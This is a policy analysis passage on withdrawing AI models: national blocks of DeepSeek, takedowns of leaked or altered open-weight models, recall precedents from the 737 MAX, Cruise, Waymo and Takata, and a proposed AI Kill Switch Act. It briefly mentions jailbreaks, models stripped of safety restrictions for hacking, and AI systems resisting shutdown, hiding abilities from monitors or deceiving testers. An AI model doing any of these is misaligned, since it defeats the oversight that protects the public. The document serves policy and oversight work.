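The third source of leverage is the cooperation of American platforms. Apple and Google control most phone app downloads outside China. Berlin's experience shows that they can turn down a regulator's request, but they respond differently to binding orders backed by penalties. A 2024 US law set fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores that continued to offer TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, without a change of ownership. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025 and restored it the next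 month, after the Justice Department assured them that they would not face penalties.

Other governments can also compel Apple and Google to remove apps from their stores, if the companies value the market enough. Apple removed WhatsApp from its Chinese store in 2024 on the government's orders. But such an order stops only new downloads, and DeepSeek's website does not depend on either company. To block the website, a state would have to order its own internet providers to do it, which it can always do, though some people will use VPNs to get around the block.

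### Asking the developer's own government

A developer's home government can act against staff and servers that other governments cannot reach. But China was unlikely to help against DeepSeek. Kamp objected to the data transfers because Chinese authorities have extensive rights to obtain data held by Chinese companies, so she would have been asking Beijing to help limit its own access.

Regulators turned to each other instead. South Korea's commission planned to strengthen cooperation among the national authorities that had responded to DeepSeek, and to continue this at the Global Privacy Assembly in Seoul in September 2025. The assembly has members from 95 countries, according to The Asia Business Daily. If regulators share their findings, it is harder for a company to give each country a different account of its operations. They can also suspend an app in many markets at once, which would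 hurt the developer more than losing access to Italy alone.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. By early October neither government had announced any use of it. If an AI agent running in one country attacked computers in the other, the channel could help the two governments identify the source sooner. OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to connect their evidence in July, even though both are American companies.

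Such a channel works only if the government receiving the warning accepts that the harm is real and wants to stop it. Neither is certain between rivals. The receiver may suspect the sender of trying to hold back a competitor, and a warning may reveal how the sender detected the attack. The channel also connects only two governments, so if a Chinese service harmed people in Italy or Malaysia, officials there would still have to write to the company and wait for a reply.

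## Removing copies of an open-weight model: LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Downloaded copies are the main problem when a model's capabilities are dangerous, though they hardly mattered to the privacy regulators who acted against DeepSeek. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can roll back every copy of a model once its weights are available for public download.

A developer or government can try to remove some copies of an open-weight model by asking a website to delete the public listing, which takes one decision by one company. It can also look for altered versions that other people have uploaded, which takes searching and judgement. Neither measure removes the copies on users' own machines.

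### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). From 24 February it offered the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA*. A week later, a user posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan.

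BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and each person who downloads the file also sends pieces to others. No central server holds the file, so Meta had no company it could ask to remove LLaMA. The download works for as long as people who have the pieces stay connected.

Copies also appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Hugging Face. Meta sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, posted a notice of one request and cautioned users against uploading the weights.

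On 20 March a company acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download LLaMA. Other users had made their own copies of the repository, called forks. Meta (2023) said in the notice that its agent had reviewed a representative number of forks and believed that all or most infringed as much as the original. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

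One notice therefore removed 403 copies of the download tool. GitHub could do this because it records which repository each fork came from, but it has no such record when somebody uploads the same files separately. The notice also had no effect on BitTorrent, and nobody could say how many copies remained. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

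### Runway deletes Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates pictures from written descriptions. The New York company Runway released it on Hugging Face in 2022, under a licence that gave everyone a permanent right to copy, alter and redistribute it. Stability AI, which had provided computing power for the training, asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of its property. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c flagged the listing as disputed while the company waited for a formal legal request. Stability AI then withdrew its complaint.

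The next removal followed a December 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory that LAION, a database of image links used to train image-generating models, contained links to sexual abuse images of children. LAION withdrew the database immediately and released a cleaned version eight months later. Cleaning the database did not change any model already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the models that could still produce such images.

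Runway deleted its listing of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Days earlier, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still publicly available. Runway described the deletion as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, and did not give safety as the reason.

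Other people's copies stayed on Hugging Face itself. At least four were there at some point after the deletion:

- A community group set up a mirror, which it last updated on 7 September 2024, nine days after Runway's deletion.
- Comfy-Org, which makes software for running image models, uploaded an archive copy. In Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the group says it is preserving the model for purposes such as testing older software.
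- The user ZXC172, in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offered a copy of the Comfy-Org copy, which was still up in July 2026.
- The user flishh, in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, offered another mirror, still up in August 2026.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was also available elsewhere. IEEE Spectrum named Civitai as a host, and in May 2026 the network company Cloudflare's documentation page *stable-diffusion-v1-5-img2img* still listed a version on the company's own servers. The total number of copies is unknown.

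The deletion did little to reduce access, because the model remained available on the community mirror. Hugging Face displayed 3.77 million downloads for the mirror on 28 April 2025 and 2.36 million on 4 November. Because the count fell, it can't be a running total, and Hugging Face normally shows downloads for the past month. The figures include repeated downloads by automated programs, so they don't give the number of users. Demand may have fallen simply because the model was getting old.

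The inconvenience to users was small. When aki0327 complained on Hugging Face's forum in 2025 that the original page had disappeared, a reply recommended the mirror. Some software broke because it fetched the model from the deleted address. For this reason, a user proposed correcting the sample code for an image model from the Chinese company ByteDance in September 2024 (CaioXapelaum, 2024).

Meta could object to every public copy of LLaMA because it had never licensed the model for redistribution, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Runway had already licensed Stable Diffusion 1.5 for redistribution, so it could delete only its own listing. A website can still remove copies of an openly licensed model under its own rules or because the law requires it.

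### What file matching can find

A website can search for copies automatically by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single number in a file produces a completely different one. If a website keeps the hash of a forbidden file, it can recognise exact copies under any name.

Hash matching would find one file in Comfy-Org's archive and miss another. Comfy-Org says the first is "hash-identical" to the file Runway uploaded. The second contains the same model with its numbers rounded to a smaller format and a short header added, so its hash is different, but it would produce nearly the same pictures.

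People routinely compress language models in a similar way. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. At four bits, it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for many laptops, but loses some quality. Different programs need different file formats, so one model can lead to dozens of files with different hashes. People usually make these files to run the model on their own computers, not to avoid detection.

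A website could instead compare the weights themselves. That should identify most compressed versions and many altered ones, because their weights stay close to the original's. It would also find harmless adaptations, such as a version a hospital trained on medical terms. This may not matter for a leaked model, since the developer objects to every copy, but if the model is openly licensed, someone has to judge what each version is for.

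Names and descriptions can help a website's moderators identify copies, because people who upload a model usually want others to find it. An uploader who hides a model's origin from moderators also hides it from most potential users, unless they share the link privately.

### How altered versions spread

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to remove safety restrictions. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, it counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the listings and nobody checked its decisions against human judgements.

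At least 1,055 accounts produced altered models, and 61 per cent of them published only one. But three accounts were responsible for 52 per cent of the compressed copies, so a website would reduce the supply more by acting against a few copiers than by pursuing hundreds of producers.

One of those three accounts, which had published 936 of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's files remain elsewhere, but does not count them. Closing another of the three would remove a lot of harmless material, because only 364 of its more than 26,000 models were in the 10a Labs count. Much of the copying is automated, so other accounts could probably take over.

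Models are also available from sources other than Hugging Face. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used altered models. Of these, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama, a separate service that installs a model with one command, and 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Deleting a model from Hugging Face would not delete a copy already on Ollama.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. The uploader had explicitly advertised the altered version for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, and that similar models from other uploaders remained. In July the site hosted more than 6,500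 models whose labels indicated that their restrictions had been removed.

Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it removed one such model and left others. Its policy depends on what a model is designed for, and a model that refuses fewer requests is not necessarily designed for attacks. But if Hugging Face removes models based on how they are advertised, an uploader can keep a model available by describing it more vaguely.

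A developer can also ask people who alter its models to remove their versions. The technology news site AI-Radar reported that one project removed altered versions of Llama from the repositories it controlled after a legal notice from Meta in 2026. The project could not remove copies that other people had made.

### How many copies a takedown has to remove

Partial removal can fail because people can keep copying the copies that remain. Suppose that in each round, every public copy becomes *g* copies, counting itself, and takedowns then remove a fraction *f* of them. Each round multiplies the number of copies by *g*(1 − *f*), so the number falls only if *f* is greater than 1 − 1/*g*.

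If the copies double each round, *g* is 2 and takedowns must remove more than half. The table starts with 10,000 copies. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Share removed each round | After one round | After three rounds | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12,000 | 17,280 | About 29,900 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 8,000 | 5,120 | About 2,600 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 80 | Fewer than one |

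At 40 per cent, the website removes 8,000 files in the first round, but there are still more copies than before. A large number of deletions is therefore poor evidence that a takedown is working, so officials would need to know how many copies remain.

The 10a Labs study gives a rough idea of a realistic value for *g*. An original and its 2.4 compressed copies make 3.4 files, and if the number of files grew that much in one round, takedowns would have to remove about 71 per cent of them. But the average of 2.4 measures how widely models spread, not how fast. The copies accumulated over as long as two years, and most people who downloaded a compressed copy probably never uploaded it again.

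Websites have to remove harmful files quickly, before many people copy them. In May 2026 a fake listing on Hugging Face imitated an open-weight model from OpenAI and installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the page recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The people behind it may have inflated the number to make the page look trustworthy. Even so, reviewing complaints once a week would be far too slow for a popular file.

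The calculation also assumes that every copy is equally easy to remove. Suppose instead that 9,000 of the 10,000 copies are on cooperative websites, which remove 90 per cent each round, and 1,000 are on a network where nobody can remove anything. In the first round, takedowns delete 81 per cent of all copies, well above the threshold. After six rounds the cooperative websites have fewer than one copy left, but the network has 64,000.

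In *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, the website Pirate Face offers open models as peer-to-peer downloads that it claims "can never be taken down". This claim is too strong, because a BitTorrent file becomes unavailable once nobody shares it, but a model that many people want is unlikely to disappear this way.

### Copies on private machines

Even if takedowns removed every public copy, anyone with a private one could upload it and start the process again. Private copies are the hardest to count. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed in many stages, across several jurisdictions, and that their use is hard to track. A download counter doesn't show whether the recipient kept the file, ran it or passed it on.

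If a machine accepts requests from the internet, an investigator can find it by scanning network addresses and ask its owner or hosting company to shut it down. Scanning cannot find a laptop that runs a model offline. Police could search the owner's home, but they would first need a reason to suspect that person. Searching the homes of thousands of unknown owners is impractical, and most of them would have done nothing wrong.

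A developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version and ask people to replace the old one. Businesses and universities would often do so, especially if the fault affected their own work, but a person who wants the model because of the fault would keep the old file. OpenAI took 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o for its users. The developer of an open-weight model could not replace copies that others have downloaded, however well it prepared. California's report proposing emergency shutdown powers concedes that models already released on independent servers are hard to disable, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

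### Nvidia and the main repository

In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In its announcement, Nvidia said that more than 18 million people used the site to share more than 3 million models, and promised to keep the site open to all developers. In late October, NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia would capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

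Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would not give the US government much new legal power, because Hugging Face is already an American company. It could make informal pressure more effective, because Nvidia has far more business at stake with the government, including sales of chips that need export licences, and can afford better moderation. But Nvidia also profits when people run models on their own hardware, so it has a commercial reason to keep as many models available as possible.

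If Hugging Face became stricter, it might also stop being a chokepoint. Developers outside the United States who thought that Washington controlled the site could publish elsewhere, for example on ModelScope, a Chinese repository. If they and their users moved, the US government would lose influence over the copies and much of its ability to see them. 10a Labs found that 38 per cent of the altered model listings on Hugging Face came from Chinese models, but it did not search ModelScope.

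### Slowing casual misuse

Takedowns can help even if some copies remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal by websites such as Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although motivated people can find copies elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering models without safeguards to everyone.

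The argument is reasonable, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 is weak support for it because users could find an identical copy by searching the same website. If Hugging Face had also removed the mirrors, users would have had to find another site, judge whether its file was safe and perhaps install new software. The fake OpenAI listing shows that this caution is justified, and people who want a model for something illegal are poorly placed to complain if the file is malicious.

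Like a national block, a takedown works better against casual misuse than against determined attackers. Many people who make sexual images of classmates would probably give up if the tool were hard to find, but a criminal service running an open-weight model needs to get the file only once.

### Control before publication

Maldonado argues that governments can intervene most usefully before an open-weight model is published, because nobody can recall it afterward, and that any required evaluation should happen then. A developer could test the model with its safety restrictions removed, since other people will remove them. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 without its restrictions complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

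A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the data it learns from, as Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues propose in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The paper cites earlier research which found that later training rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin layer over them, and a little more training can bring the abilities back. If the model never learned the material, there is less to bring back. Filtering works best for knowledge that appears in recognisable documents, and a user who has those documents can still give them to the model.

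A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights. OpenAI needed about three days of public use to notice GPT-4o's flattery, which its tests had missed, and Anthropic learned of the Fable jailbreak within days of release. A developer that found such a fault during the hosted period could still withdraw the model. The drawback is that outside researchers, some of whom find faults the developer has missed, would have to wait for the weights they need to study the model properly.

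Rules about publication do not prevent theft or leaks. Meta decided not to publish LLaMA and approved applicants case by case, but the weights were public within about a week. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model has to limit who receives the file as well as who may publish it.

These rules also bind only developers within the government's jurisdiction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Chinese companies have become major suppliers of open-weight models, and estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, an ability that the United States keeps out of American open models could appear in a foreign one within about a year. The delay would still give software companies time to repair flaws that such a model could find.

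## Aircraft groundings and vehicle recalls as precedents: the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise

A developer that has published a model's weights is in a similar position to a manufacturer that has already sold a faulty product. Regulators of aircraft and cars have dealt with such products for decades. In 2019, aviation regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX within eight days of a crash. The recall of Takata's air bags began in 2014, and millions of cars still have the faulty part.

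### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Investigators traced both crashes to a malfunction in the aircraft's new flight-control software.

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its other MAX aircraft the same day. On 11 March China became the first country to act, ordering its airlines to stop flying their 96 MAX aircraft by 6 p.m. Indonesia followed nine hours later, and Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the EU, India and others did so on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX, said on 11 March that the aircraft was still airworthy. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, hours after Canada had joined some 40 other countries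 in barring it (Miller and Gillies, 2019, *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*). By 18 March airlines had stopped flying all 387 MAX aircraft, which had been making 8,600 flights a week.

The American order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), let aircraft already in the air complete their flights but not take off again. About 30 were over the United States at the time. Airlines could also get permits to fly empty aircraft to a base for storage or repair. An order to stop AI agents may need similar exceptions, since stopping an agent partway through moving a company's files could leave the files in a worse state than letting it finish.

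The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the aircraft needed four design changes, and operators had to test a sensor system and make a trial flight with each aircraft. The FAA also had to approve each airline's new pilot training. These conditions were public, whereas Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the terms for Fable 5's return in private letters.

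### Why the grounding held

Every civil aircraft is on a national register and carries its registration on the outside. Only 59 airlines operated the MAX, so regulators knew whom to contact and could check whether an aircraft had moved.

An airline also needs a certificate to operate. Under the order, an airline could lose its certificate for disobeying, so one that flew a single MAX risked losing the right to fly any aircraft.

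Each country controls its own airspace, so other countries could bar an American aircraft without the FAA's agreement. When the airline Norwegian tried to move a MAX from Málaga to Stockholm in June 2019, Germany refused to let it in, and it landed in France. National measures against an AI service are much weaker, as Italy's order to DeepSeek showed.

Airlines could also use other aircraft, and passengers could book with other airlines. Switching aircraft was harder for some airlines. Air Canada had no older 737s, so Canada's regulator let it make 11 MAX flights, partly to keep its senior training pilots qualified.

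### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software mistook the impact for a collision from the side and pulled the car over, dragging her.

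On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered an "immediate suspension" of Cruise's driverless cars, as quoted in Just Auto's *Cruise recalls all cars off the road*. Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human operator. Two days later it stopped its driverless cars everywhere. Cruise's report calls this pause proactive but lists the DMV's decision among the reasons for it.

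Cruise recalled 950 cars in November, when its driverless cars had already stopped operating. It identified the cars from its software release records and had no customers to notify, because Cruise and General Motors owned them all. Engineers had written an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, and Cruise promised to install it before any driverless car returned to the road.

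A recall in the United States requires a manufacturer to fix a safety defect, but it doesn't necessarily stop people from using the product in the meantime. When Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced a recall in June 2026, ABC11 first reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) that the cars were coming off the road, then corrected the story. In the Cruise case, the DMV used its permit power to stop the cars in California.

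Cruise also had a duty to report crashes, and it filed a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, the day after the collision. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that this report had left out the dragging and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. One of the DMV's stated reasons for the suspension was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

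The permit therefore let officials punish a misleading report as well as stop the cars. A duty to report AI incidents would need similar penalties for misleading reports, and officials would need access to the system's logs to check what the developer told them.

### Waymo's updates

Waymo can change all of its cars without asking anyone to take them to a garage. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated the cars' maps the same day, while it worked on a permanent repair. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) explains that Waymo could act at once because it owned all of the nearly 3,800 cars in the recall.

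A software update can reach every car and still fail to fix the fault. In late 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. It had updated all of them by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). School officials in Austin then reported five more incidents that month. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

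Waymo had a similar problem when it restricted its cars only where it had seen a fault. In mid-April 2026, some cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo limited freeway driving in that city. On 18 May, seven cars entered construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

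In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of such incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on the repair. A developer that restricts an AI model for one customer or in one product should check whether the same fault exists for its other customers or in its other products.

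### Twelve years of Takata repairs

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made air bag inflators that can explode in a crash and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. The inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and injured about 400, according to CarDealershipGuy News' *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*. Nobody can repair an inflator remotely, so each owner has to take the car to a dealer, and the dealer needs a replacement part.

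By October 2015, carmakers had fixed only 22.5 per cent of the 23.4 million air bags then under recall, according to *Takata Recall Update*. Two years later, nearly two-thirds of the affected cars had still not been repaired, according to Claims Journal's *Unrepaired Takata Airbags Remain in Two-Thirds of U.S. Vehicles* (2017). Regulators added more cars until the recall covered more than 40 million. In 2026, 12 years after the recall began, 4.8 million of them, about 12 per cent, were still on the road with the old part.

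Greater effort raised the repair rate for the most dangerous vehicles. Carmakers told owners of certain 2006 Ford Rangers not to drive them, and the share repaired rose from 6 per cent in January 2018 to 82 per cent that October, according to NHTSA (2018). NHTSA says carmakers used data analysis to find owners, and state motor vehicle departments later joined the effort.

The Takata recall was unusually large, but many smaller recalls are also incomplete. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives rates from 0 to 100 per cent after two years. The agency warns against comparing these rates, because cars differ in age and some repairs have to wait for parts.

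### Comparing aircraft and cars with AI models

The features that helped regulators stop aircraft and cars exist for AI only in part.

| | 737 MAX | Robotaxis | Cars with Takata air bags | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | National aircraft registers | Company records | Vehicle registrations | Developer's records, if complete | None |
| Central update | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
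| Licence to operate | Airline and aircraft certificates | State permit, as in California | Vehicle registration | None in the United States | None |
| Duty to report | Accidents and defects | Crashes | Defects | New and limited | New and limited for developers, none for users |
| Substitutes | Other aircraft | Cars with drivers | Few while the car is being repaired | Other models | Other models, and copies of the same one |

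A hosted model is easier to stop than a fleet of aircraft. Anthropic and Amazon withdrew Fable 5 everywhere they sold it in under five hours, while the MAX groundings took about a week because each country decided separately. The developer of a hosted model doesn't have to bring hundreds of machines back to a base or inspect them before restoring the service.

Aircraft are easier to stop than AI systems only because they are listed in a register. An airline knows where its planes are, but OpenAI took nine days after the Hugging Face discovery to find and stop every version of its research model. A developer could keep a list of every saved version, who is running it and on which machines, and regulators could require that list without asking to see the model.

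The Commerce Department had no licence to suspend, so it had to use export controls in June. An agency that licensed Fable could have suspended the model itself or limited it to certain uses, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it drive on other streets. The FAA also provided the written notice and right of appeal that Maldonado wants for AI shutdowns. It gave its reasons in the order, and anyone with a substantial interest could go to court within 60 days.

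An open-weight model is harder to recall than an air bag. States register cars, so NHTSA can estimate how many still have defective Takata air bags and write to their owners. Unlike a criminal with a dangerous AI model, these owners have good reason to cooperate, because the repair is free and the air bag could kill them.

Old cars are also eventually scrapped, and people can't copy an inflator the way they can copy a model file. If a model had spread to a million computers and its developer matched Takata's 12-year result, about 120,000 copies would remain, and people could make more from any of them. Asking people to register before downloading would help slightly, because the developer could then warn the first recipients, though not the people they passed the file to.

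### Acting before the cause is known

The FAA grounded the MAX without knowing why the two aircraft had crashed. It said in its order that new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking showed "some similarities" between the crashes, which justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". China had grounded the plane two days earlier with less evidence. European regulators said they had no direct access to the investigation, and that two fatal accidents in under six months were unusual for such a new aircraft.

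A rough calculation supports the European argument. Suppose a normal modern airliner has one fatal crash in every 3 million flights. The MAX fleet was growing and made 8,600 flights a week when regulators grounded it, so it made at most about 162,000 flights in the 132 days between the crashes. The chance of another crash in that time by bad luck would have been about 5 per cent (162,000 divided by 3 million). With well over a hundred people on a typical flight, that was a good reason to stop the aircraft and investigate, though it does not prove a shared defect.

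Officials seldom have the figures to do this for AI. They would need to know how many requests the suspect model has handled, which its developer knows, and how often a typical model contributes to serious harm. Nobody has a reliable figure for that rate, because victims often can't tell that an attacker used AI.

In June 2026 the government had a demonstration of what Fable could do when jailbroken, and it suspected misuse but had not confirmed it. Waiting for a confirmed attack would have given officials better evidence but also allowed the attack to happen.

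Regulators can more easily justify an early halt if they can also say what would end it. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and nobody died. The FAA grounded the affected MAX 9s the next day and ordered inspections. The grounding lasted 20 days, and the suspected fault was in one part that mechanics could check. Blocking one known jailbreak can be similar, because testers can retry the technique after the repair. A model that has learned to deceive its testers would be more like the MAX grounded in 2019, which could not return to service until engineers had understood and corrected the design.

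### Who pays for a mistake

If the 737 MAX had turned out to be safe, Boeing and the airlines would have paid most of the cost of grounding it unnecessarily. Boeing estimated a loss of $18.4 billion for 2019 and had to compensate airlines, and customers cancelled 183 MAX orders that year. Passengers lost some flights, but most could travel another way. Boeing still had reason to accept the grounding, because another crash would have cost it far more. On the day of the FAA's order, it recommended suspending the whole fleet, although it maintained that the aircraft was safe, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*.

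The developer and its customers bear the costs of a mistaken AI shutdown, as they did in June 2026. Airlines could seek compensation for the 737 MAX grounding because Boeing had sold them a defective aircraft. Businesses that lost access to Fable probably had nobody to claim from, because its developer denied that the model was dangerous. The government that ordered the shutdown paid nothing, just as the FAA would have paid nothing for a mistaken grounding. If a government had to compensate customers for a mistaken order, it would examine the evidence more carefully, but it might also hesitate in a real emergency.

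Airlines and aircraft makers expect to pay when passengers die, so they share the cost if officials wait too long to act. By contrast, victims of a fraud or cyberattack carried out with an AI model usually have no contract with its developer and may never learn the developer's name. Unless courts hold developers liable for such harm, both developers and their customers have a financial reason to prefer that officials wait.

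The FAA grounded the 737 MAX two days after China did, and could still ground every MAX in the United States. With an open-weight model, delay is likely to do more harm than a mistaken takedown. A website that removes a harmless model can restore it the next day, but it can't recall the copies people make of a harmful one while officials wait.

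## Arranging emergency cooperation in advance: the US, California, UK, EU and China

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX at once because Congress had given it that power decades earlier and every airline already worked under its rules. The US government had no such arrangement with AI developers in June 2026. In criticising the Fable 5 order, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it or by what standard, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

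Before an emergency, governments can settle whom to call at each company, what the company must be able to switch off, what evidence justifies an order and who hears appeals. They can ask companies to agree to these arrangements or require them by law. By December 2026 the US government was still relying on voluntary agreements, while the EU already had legal powers over AI models.

### What American developers have promised

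In August 2024 the Commerce Department's testing body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements covered testing and joint research, which helped officials find dangers, but they did not settle how to stop a model. The executive order of 2 June 2026 also relied on voluntary cooperation.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These terms do not set up an emergency contact or a drill, though an auditor might notice that a company has no working shutdown procedure. The accord is also unenforceable.

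On 16 October, three federal agencies published the nearest thing to a shared emergency plan, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the practices deal with agents that take significant actions without being told to. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A week earlier, the White House's Super Intelligence Force had called on companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The request went further than OpenAI's own plan, but companies that ignore it face no penalty.

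Companies also differ on when a problem becomes an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that developers' published safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation and no clear thresholds for an emergency response. OpenAI's staff treated the 27 June alert as a technical matter, but another company might have called the government over the same evidence. Developers could agree on a threshold without waiting for Congress.

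### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system.

The text before the U.S. Congress covers a system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, the company offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

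A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. A backup or earlier version would make a shutdown less disruptive, as Opus 4.8 did for Fable's customers.

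Under the bill, officials could give an emergency order only after deciding that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred. The first is a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The second is a system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The third is unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The fourth is a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

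Only the third kind requires damage, so officials could sometimes act before anyone was harmed, but they would still have to show that something had already happened. A credible warning could not justify an emergency order, though it could justify the milder measures if the department wrote them into its rules.

Before giving an order, the department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit or inspection and report to Congress.

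A company could appeal, but the system would stay off in the meantime. The company would have 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the department to reconsider. The department would have five days to reply, and under the bill, no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. An innocent company could lose its product for a week before the department answered, and for longer before a judge ruled.

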